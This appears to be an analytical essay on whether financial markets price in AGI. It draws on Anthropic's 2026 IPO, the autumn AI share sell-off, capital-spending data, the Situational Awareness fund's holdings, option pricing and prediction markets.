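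Shareholders also get only part of what a company's products are worth. Competition could pass most of the gains from AI to customers through lower prices. OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Halperin told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but less than Google or Apple. Chow and colleagues thought a government might well nationalise a company that built transformative AI.

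Some companies had also agreed to cap their investors' returns. In January 2023, Microsoft's return from its investment in OpenAI was rumoured to be capped at $105 billion. Even if Microsoft had been certain to receive all of it immediately, this would have been only about 6% of its market value. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% when it announced the investment, and the investment could hardly have raised them much more, whatever investors thought about AGI.

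AI progress at one company can also lower another's share price. In November 2025, a week after Google released Gemini 3, which it had trained on its own chips, Nvidia lost nearly $200 billion of market value in a day, while Google's parent company Alphabet gained 0.5% (The Irish Times' *Nvidia shares tumble on signs Google gaining upper hand in AI* (2025)). A fall in Nvidia's share price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress has slowed.

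Chow and colleagues add that extinction would make every share worthless. It would also make bonds worthless, so an investor who sees a 20% chance of extinction should value both at 20% less, and her choice between them doesn't change. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who bought into a company whose founders had warned of catastrophe. They profit if the fears are overblown, and their investment won't matter if the fears are right.

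A commenter suggested comparing AI shares with other shares to avoid the discount-rate problem. This also removes most of the effect of extinction risk, but it measures only how much more profit investors expect AI companies to make than other companies. The measure is also imperfect, because AI companies earn more of their profits in the distant future, so a rise in interest rates lowers their share prices more.

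### What shares offer someone who expects AGI

For an investor who expects AGI and has limited money, buying shares has a large advantage over shorting bonds. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion in early 2023 and $5.78 trillion on 6 October 2026, so someone who held its shares throughout had about 14 times her original money. Shorting $100 of thirty-year inflation-linked bonds would earn about $55 if the real yield jumped from 3.2% to 6%. Nvidia's shares also made their gain even though AGI had not arrived.

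Another commenter on the appendix thought chip shares were at least as good a guide to AI expectations as interest rates. Chow and colleagues had objected that the market might expect an unlisted company to develop AGI. The commenter replied that most chipmakers are listed, that unlisted competitors have trouble displacing them, and that their shares have mostly risen when people expected demand for computer hardware to grow soon.

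However, some people have reason to buy AI shares even if they consider AGI no more likely than other investors do. Someone who plans to donate her wealth to AI safety research would find money most useful if AGI arrives soon, so she should buy shares that would do well in that case, even if she doesn't think they are underpriced. Many such buyers would push AI share prices above what expected profits justify.

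### Reading a valuation backwards

A share price cannot show directly what investors expect, but one can calculate how much profit a company would need to justify it. Suppose that investors require a return of 12% a year, that the company pays no dividends for five years, and that its shares then cost 25 times its yearly earnings. The profit it needs in the fifth year is

market value × 1.12^5 / 25

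For a company worth $2 trillion, this comes to about $141 billion.

World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of that is paid to workers, so the world's wage bill is at least $50 trillion. The company's required profit is less than 0.3% of the wage bill. If it kept 27.5% of its revenue as profit, it would need sales of about $513 billion, or 1% of the wage bill. It could reach those sales without AGI by selling software that saves employers a few percent of their wage costs.

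The required profit is weak evidence of how much AI does for the economy. A company valued at $2 trillion could earn the $140 billion a year it needs by keeping 1.4% of the value from an AI industry that creates $10 trillion a year, or 70% of the value from one that creates $200 billion.

The table applies the same calculation to actual market values in autumn 2026. The prices come from IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash*, The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026), The Paypers, and CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

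| Company and date | Market value | Yearly profit needed in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 6 October (record) | $5.78 trillion | $407 billion |
| Nvidia, 5 November | $4.39 trillion | $309 billion |
| Nvidia, 1 December | about $3.8 trillion | $268 billion |
| Alphabet, 20 November (during trading) | $3.44 trillion | $243 billion |
| Anthropic, 19 November (first day) | $1.3 trillion | $92 billion |
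| Anthropic, 3 December | $1.63 trillion | $115 billion |

Microsoft, the other large cloud company near the top of the market, was worth more than Alphabet on 20 November.

To justify its record share price in October, Nvidia needed a yearly profit by 2031 slightly larger than its yearly revenue at the time, which was running at about $385 billion. That is ambitious, but Nvidia has grown faster than such calculations required before. In December 2025, the valuation expert Aswath Damodaran of New York University estimated that the company needed revenue of about $590 billion a year by 2030 to justify its price, according to Blockworks' *The incredible, incomprehensible, possibly impossible world of trillion-dollar tech valuations*. By late summer 2026, Nvidia was forecasting revenue of $108 billion for the current quarter, which is nearly three quarters of that level when annualized.

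Nvidia's price in early 2023 counts against the idea that a minority's belief shows up first in share prices. To justify its $400 billion valuation, the company needed a profit of only about $28 billion a year by 2028. Investors such as Shulman already expected much more demand for chips, but they had evidently not bought enough shares to make the price reflect it. The price rose as Nvidia's sales did. Nvidia is only one company, and people remember it because it did so well, but its case fits Shulman's other claim, that a small minority cannot outbid everybody else.

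The calculation is also sensitive to the discount rate. If investors paid 25 times earnings while requiring a 12% annual return, they must have expected later profits to grow by about 8% a year, assuming the company paid out everything it earned. If belief in AGI raised the required return to 15% and left expected growth unchanged, they would pay only about 14 times earnings. The $2 trillion company would then need a profit of $282 billion, twice as much as before. So if AGI doubled expected profits and raised interest rates by three points, the share price would stay the same.

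### How many probabilities fit one price

One could try to extract a probability of AGI by treating the price as an average of two values:

price = (1 − p) × N + p × A

*p* is the probability of AGI, N is the company's value today if AGI does not come, and A is its value today if AGI does come. The table shows which values of *p* fit a price of $2 trillion. A could be zero if AGI led to extinction or to nationalisation without compensation.

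| Value without AGI | A = 0 | A = $6 trillion | A = $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | none fits | 27% | 8% |
| $1 trillion | none fits | 20% | 5% |
| $1.5 trillion | none fits | 11% | 3% |
| $2 trillion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $2.5 trillion | 20% | none fits | none fits |

Nobody can observe N because, as a commenter on the appendix noted, there is no Nvidia in a world without AGI whose price one could look up. An investor who thinks the company is worth $1 trillion without AGI would infer a 5% to 20% probability of AGI from the price, while one who thinks it is worth $2 trillion would infer zero. The last row shows that the price could be high even if investors saw a fair chance of AGI and expected it to ruin them.

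A company's share price also does not show when investors expect AGI. Suppose AGI would make the company worth $50 trillion. At a required return of 12%, that $50 trillion is worth about $16 trillion today if AGI arrives in ten years and about $5 trillion if it arrives in twenty. A 10% chance of AGI in ten years would therefore add about $1.6 trillion to the company's market value today, and so would a 31% chance of AGI in twenty years.

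### Anthropic's flotation

Until November 2026, neither of the two leading AI laboratories had listed its shares. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its shares were priced at $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Including a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia, the share sale raised more than $107 billion, the most in history. At the close, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue.

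A fairly small group could have set that price. Anthropic and its founders sold about 980 million shares to the public for $81 billion, about 7% of the company. Index funds, which buy regardless of price, may take up to 30% of those shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Shulman's hypothetical believers could have bought the whole offering twelve times. If investors convinced of AGI were holding the price up, they did not do so for long, because the shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November before rising to a record $122.18 by 3 December.

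The investors who discussed Anthropic's IPO price beforehand seem to have been thinking about sales in the next few years. Wang reports in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* that the valuation depended on revenue in 2028, which is further ahead than Wall Street usually looks. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. PitchBook (2026) calculated that even investors' May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

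Damodaran looked further ahead, to 2036. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that he valued Anthropic at $1.475 trillion, assuming revenue of $1 trillion by that year, an operating margin of 27.5% and a required return of 9.74%. He estimated that the company would be worth $4.04 trillion if revenue reached $1.5 trillion and computing became cheaper, and that it would not survive if revenue reached only $200 billion. None of these cases includes extinction or explosive growth, so Anthropic's value without AGI could be anything from zero to $4 trillion.

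He expects AI to replace some highly paid office workers and its makers to sell at least $5 trillion of products a year, about a tenth of the world's wage bill. Even if all of those sales were extra output, reaching that level over ten years would add only about half a percentage point a year to world growth. An investor could therefore accept his whole forecast and still expect growth far below 30%.

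Damodaran later lowered his estimate to $77 a share (Asianet Newsable, *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*). If $77 is the value without AGI, and AGI would make the shares worth ten times as much, the first day's closing price implies a 2.9% chance of AGI. No positive probability fits the low six days later, and the price on 3 December implies 6.5%. Investors are unlikely to have changed their minds about AGI this much in two weeks.

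### The autumn sell-off

Anthropic went public during a steep fall in AI shares. On 5 November, Nvidia lost 9% and an index of chip companies fell about 12%. On 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell as low as $124.50, 49% below their high for the year. The seven largest technology companies lost more than $4 trillion of market value in a month and a half, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026).

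Analysts mostly gave reasons that had little to do with when AGI might arrive. Democrats had won the midterm elections, which made restrictions on data centres more likely. Investors worried about debt and about AI companies financing each other's purchases. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and that the company gained nearly $1 trillion in a day when the board reinstated him on 23 November. His reinstatement moved Nvidia's value by more than twice what the whole company was worth in early 2023.

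Meanwhile, the news about AI pointed towards faster progress. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on some tests almost twice as fast as a year before. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts five months earlier, partly because of this estimate. If share prices mainly tracked timelines, AI shares should have risen, unless a higher discount rate outweighed the better prospects. Long-term bond yields did not jump in the first week of November, so a higher discount rate is unlikely to explain the fall in AI shares that week.

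The sell-off is not good evidence that investors had given up on AI either. By 1 December, share prices were recovering, and the S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year. A fall in prices also does not undo investment already made when prices were high. In Caballero's model, temporary over-optimism leads companies to build AI capital they would not otherwise have built. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy keeps the extra capital after prices fall. In that case, investors could overvalue shares and still make advanced AI arrive sooner.

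### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer expectations from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The five companies were forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. They assume that managers invest until one more data centre would only just earn its required return, and ask how productive AI must have become to justify this much spending.

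They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, the companies owned about $620 billion of it. Suppose they then decided that they needed *m* times as much. Over four years they would have to buy the extra equipment and keep replacing what wore out, which would cost

$620 billion × (1.75m − 0.75)

Actual and planned spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, which gives an *m* of about 2.7. In the model, the equipment companies want is proportional to productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor.

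This increase alone would add only about 5% to American output by 2030. The paper's larger figures of 20% and 58% require one or two more jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty rather than estimating it from the spending data. Even the scenario with two more jumps, which they call the singularity, adds an average of 8.3 percentage points a year to growth from 2024 to 2030, far less than the 30% growth in the 2023 argument.

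For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate a 4% yearly chance of another jump. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, so a 4% chance of one each year produces roughly that growth. But this attributes all the expected growth in dividends to AI. The result also depends much more on the assumed 8% than on share prices. A 10% fall in share prices would raise the dividend yield to only 1.18% and barely change the estimate, whereas a required return of 6% would reduce it to about 3%.

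The spending might also overstate managers' expectations. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that cloud companies invest partly to avoid losing customers. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that companies racing for the same market may together build more than it can support. When they repeated the calculation as if each company were investing only for itself, the implied productivity gain ranged from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This makes it less likely that a race explains all the spending, though all five companies could still be too optimistic.

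The spending and the share prices are good evidence that managers and investors expect AI to make a great deal of money. They would be evidence that managers and investors expect something closer to AGI if the amounts became too large for an ordinary industry. By the earlier calculation, AI companies worth $200 trillion would need profits of about $14 trillion a year, more than a quarter of the world's wage bill. Nvidia, Alphabet and Anthropic together were worth about $9 trillion in late 2026. But even investors who were sure of AGI might never pay $200 trillion for AI companies, because they would expect rivals, governments and higher interest rates to reduce the companies' value substantially.

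## How common the belief is among investors and what their holdings show

In January 2023 Carl Shulman guessed that investors who expected AGI by the 2030s and invested accordingly held less than $1 trillion in total. He pointed out that financial analysts and consultants almost never discussed AGI, and that the few who mentioned it generally said they would not consider it. The argument that a minority cannot move prices depends on this guess, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

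### What fund managers and analysts say

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers covered 169 people managing $461 billion in November 2026, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, and 52% expected a large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech nella misura più ampia* (2026) adds that 34% considered an AI bubble the biggest extreme risk to markets, while 31% chose a credit crisis at large AI cloud companies. These questions concern spending, debt and share prices, so a manager could answer all of them without having any opinion about AGI.

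Investors can also be enthusiastic about AI without expecting AGI. Böhmer (2025) reports in *Fondsmanager halten KI-Blase mehrheitlich für das größte Marktrisiko* that in the same survey a year earlier, 53% of managers said AI was already raising productivity and nearly 95% expected it to within a few years. But 53% also thought AI shares were in a bubble. Janus Henderson's *2026 investor survey perspectives on ai* (2026) found a similar mixture among 1,000 affluent Americans: 61% expected AI to help their returns over five years, and 67% feared a bubble within one year.

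The figure that comes closest to measuring belief in AGI is much higher. *Investors Believe AI Breakthrough Close* (Cheesley, 2026) reports a survey of professional investors who together manage $513 billion. Of these, 96% expected a tenfold increase in computing power to bring a "breakthrough" in what AI can do. But "breakthrough" could mean anything from AGI to a better coding assistant, and the London fund manager that paid for the survey runs an AI fund.

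In September 2026, after Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, whether investors cared (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). Sarma said they did not, and that the question did not usually come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. One investor worried more about an AI company causing a costly software failure, as CrowdStrike had done with a faulty update. Investors have little reason to discuss a risk they cannot hedge, so these answers are weaker evidence of disbelief than they seem.

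Investors seem to treat even good news about AI as evidence of which laboratory is ahead. When Jensen Huang declared that OpenAI's Astra was AGI, shares in CoreWeave rose 15%, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies gaining were those most dependent on OpenAI. According to Mint, Goldman Sachs expected the S&P 500 to rise 17% over the next year, which would be a good return but not an unusual one. A Morningstar commentary on AI and growth calls predictions of 30% annual growth "breathless".

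### Expert forecasts of AGI and of growth

AI experts take AGI much more seriously, although the dates they forecast depend on how AGI is defined. The table combines forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), The Business Times, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events.

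| Who | What they were forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if it happens, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 80% by 2100; if it happens, median 2047 |
| Large expert survey | High-level machine intelligence | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
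| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| AI Futures Project | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| 69 economists | AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks | 14% by 2030 |

The experts in the first row also gave a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2039 if it arrives this century. Multiplying this by the 80% gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039. In the 2023 model of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, a 20% chance by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points to the thirty-year real rate. If every investor agreed with these experts, the effect would be only slightly larger. Yields have moved by more than that since 2023 for other reasons.

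That model also assumes that AI raises growth to 30% a year, which the economists do not expect. Karger and colleagues, who include Halperin, asked them to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. They thought power plants and factories would take years to build and companies would be slow to adopt the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the survey, gives the economists' typical 80% range for growth in that scenario as 1% to 7%.

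An investor who shared the median economist's view and then became certain of rapid AI progress would expect one extra percentage point of growth. With a γ of 1, that would raise the real interest rate by one percentage point, not 28. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about the economic effects of very capable AI, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. So what few investors believe in may be explosive growth or extinction, rather than AGI itself. Many investors could put a 10% or 20% chance on AGI and still see no reason to sell bonds.

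### What holdings reveal that prices hide

In the earlier example of a contract on AGI, a convinced minority and a mild belief shared by everyone led to the same price of 3.9 cents, but only the convinced minority would have bought any contracts. The demand formula for traders with logarithmic utility also works in reverse. If a trader spends a share *f* of her wealth on contracts at a price π, her probability must be

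q = π + f(1 − π)

Someone who puts 10% of her wealth into the contract at 3.9 cents therefore believes the chance is about 13.5%.

This depends heavily on her risk aversion, γ. If γ is 3 instead of 1, she would hold that much only if she thought the chance was about 70%. Holdings show fairly reliably which investors are more optimistic than the market, but not how much more optimistic they are.

Holdings, short interest and trading volume can all provide evidence of disagreement among investors. If all investors had the same beliefs and needs, they would own shares in the same proportions, so a fund with half its money in two companies probably disagrees with the market about them. Short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short, shows how much they are betting against a company. Trading volume is less useful because people who disagree can keep the same positions for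 years. It mostly reflects changes in opinions or in the need for cash.

American rules require large investment managers to report their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The form covers listed shares and options on them, but leaves out short positions, Treasury bonds and stakes in private companies. A fund could therefore bet heavily against government bonds without the bet appearing on its form.

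### Situational Awareness

The best-known fund that invests on the expectation of AGI is Situational Awareness. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an essay of the same name in 2024 and that year described the fund as an AGI investment firm. Its first backers were the technology entrepreneurs Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, according to Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner started the fund with Carl Shulman as his partner, so Shulman's side of the 2023 argument has a public investment record.

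The fund's size depends on what one counts. The table draws on that article, on Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026), on Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026), and on Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), which ridicules the fund's latest letter to investors but quotes it at length.

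| Date | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Starting capital | $100 million to $225 million |
| Start of 2026 | Investors' money | just over $4 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | Listed shares and options | $20.2 billion |
| Early July 2026 | Everything, including loans and private stakes | about $45 billion |
| After the July losses | Mostly private stakes | about $10 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | Listed shares and options | about $1.6 billion |

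The fund earned 193% in 2025, which would have turned even $225 million into about $660 million. Most of the $4 billion must therefore have come from new clients, who were evidently willing to invest with a believer who had a good record. In the first half of 2026, the fund gained another 439%.

In June the memory-chip makers SanDisk and Micron made up 56% of the shares and options the fund reported. In July AI shares fell, while shares in software companies that the fund had sold short rose. The fund had borrowed to enlarge its bets, and it lost 67% in a month. Its banks demanded more collateral, and on 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of its listed shares in a single block. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* reports that those shares rose by 20% or more that day. If the forced selling had been holding down their prices, one fund with borrowed money had been moving the prices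 of several large companies, though only for days or weeks.

Between June and September, the holdings in the fund's filings fell by more than 90%, but Aschenbrenner had not become less confident about AI. Freedom Bunker reports that in his November letter he predicts superintelligence by 2028 and expects Nvidia and most other large companies to be worth little. Anyone judging the fund's beliefs from its filings would have thought it had given up on AI, but its holdings depended on its lenders' willingness to keep lending as much as on its opinions.

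According to its letter, the fund also expects bond prices to collapse, as Chow and colleagues would predict. But it has repaid its loans and closed its short positions, so apart from buying options, it can do little except avoid bonds. If it follows that policy, even the best-known believers are putting almost no pressure on bond yields.

The fund's forecasts give an idea of how far believers and the market disagree. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026) reports that the fund thinks Anthropic's annualized revenue could reach $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under tighter restrictions, while analysts expect total revenue of $130 billion for the year. The higher rate is 15 times the current one, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important*. If growth were steady, revenue for 2027 would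 be about $410 billion in the optimistic case, about three times what analysts expect, and about $205 billion under tighter restrictions.

Michael Burry, the investor who foresaw the subprime crisis, has bet the other way. He said in November that he held a large position in options that pay off if Nvidia, the Nasdaq 100 or a fund of chip shares falls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. His bet is on share prices, so he could win it even if AGI arrived in 2030.

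### Founders, employees and backers of the laboratories

The largest holdings that might belong to believers are shares in the AI laboratories. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, when the public held only about 7% of its shares. The other owners, including its founders, employees and early investors, held about $1.2 trillion, more than Shulman's guess for all believers in 2023.

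However, many of them own the shares for other reasons. Google and Nvidia, which bought shares in the private sale, also sell chips or computing power to AI companies. Employees receive shares as pay and often cannot sell them immediately. Up to 303 million Anthropic shares, about 2% of the company, could become available for sale on 15 December, according to IBTimes UK. Even heavy selling would be hard to interpret, because an employee might sell because she doubts the company's future, has nearly all her wealth in one company, or expects AGI soon and wants to spend the money first.

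Anthropic is one of Situational Awareness's largest investments, and, according to the Hindustan Times, Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive. People with such ties may know more about a laboratory, but they are also likely to share its outlook, so their investments are not independent evidence.

If committed believers owned all $1.2 trillion, they would hold roughly 0.3% of the world's wealth. By the earlier bond formula, they would raise the thirty-year yield by about one basis point if they spent in proportion to their wealth. Adding the owners of OpenAI and other AI companies might double or triple that effect, but it would still be too small to see. Shulman's guess still seems to be the right order of magnitude, at least for people convinced enough to invest on the belief.

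Such a group can still move a small company's share price. Shares in SharonAI, which rents out computing power, rose by more than 50% after Aschenbrenner recommended the company in his letter, according to the Hindustan Times. His fund already owned $441 million of its shares at the end of September. The letter probably persuaded readers to buy, since the fund's earlier purchases had not stopped the shares from falling 58% in October.

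### Options on extreme gains

A share price averages over good and bad outcomes, but option prices can show how likely a particular outcome is. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $100, a two-year call with a strike of $300 costs $1.50, and one with a strike of $310 costs $1.40. Someone who buys the first and sells the second pays 10 cents. She receives $10 if the share ends above $310 and nothing if it ends below $300. Ignoring interest, these prices imply about a 1% chance that the share triples, because 10 cents is 1% of $10.

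Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that one can do this at every strike and recover the odds of every possible share price. If C(K) is the price of a call with strike K, *h* is a small gap between strikes, and the option has T years to run, then

odds of ending above K ≈ (1 + r)^T × (C(K) − C(K + h)) / h

These odds differ from the probabilities investors have in mind, because investors pay more for a dollar in futures where they expect to need it more. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that AI makes the share triple. If they would be five times as rich in that future and have a γ of 1, a dollar there is worth a fifth as much to them, and the options imply odds of only about 1%. If AI would leave them poorer, as in Andrew Chen's model, where a dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable, the options imply odds of about 14%. Converting these odds to a probability therefore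 requires knowing whether investors expect AI to make them richer or poorer.

Most exchange-traded share options expire within about three years, so their prices cannot show whether investors expect AGI in 2035. A share price can also triple without AGI, as Nvidia's has.

An investor who expects AGI and buys options can lose only what she paid for them, and no broker can demand more collateral and close her position before she is proved right. The fund Situational Awareness held call options on $1.04 billion of shares at the end of September, about two-thirds of the total in its filing. But the filing values options by the shares they cover and gives neither the strike price nor what the fund paid, so it does not show whether the fund was betting on extreme gains or ordinary ones.

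### Prediction markets on AGI

Prediction markets could measure expectations of AGI directly, but their growth has come mostly from sports. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported in January 2026 that monthly trading had risen from millions of dollars to billions, and that sports made up 81% of trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

The AI prediction markets that attract money are about something narrower than AGI. By 14 August 2026, people had traded $8.7 million on Kalshi over which company would have the best AI at the end of the year, and Anthropic's Claude was the favourite at 66%, according to Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). Situational Awareness's stake in SharonAI alone was worth 50 times the amount traded in that market. Total trading on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had reached only $319,365, although the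 company was worth more than a trillion dollars.

The Kalshi market works because a public ranking of AI models settles it, and nothing comparable exists for AGI. A contract that pays when a company announces AGI measures the company's publicity, and Huang has already declared AGI three times by Roytburg's count. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks whether most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. That question is clearer, but answering it means forecasting other people's opinions. Even a company's value can be ambiguous. Polymarket's bettors favoured $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion for Anthropic, but its value after the first day of trading was below that range if the shares it may still have to issue are excluded, and above it if they are included.

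A contract on AGI by 2035 would also tie up money for about nine years. Suppose everyone thinks the chance is 15%, the platform pays no interest, and Treasury bills pay 4.26% a year. A dollar in bills would grow to about $1.46 over that time, so nobody would pay more than about 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by then. Nor would anyone pay more than about 58 cents for the opposite contract, which is the only way to bet against a price that is too high. Any price between about 10 and 42 cents for the first contract could then persist without anyone wanting to trade. Some platforms do pay interest, which narrows this range.
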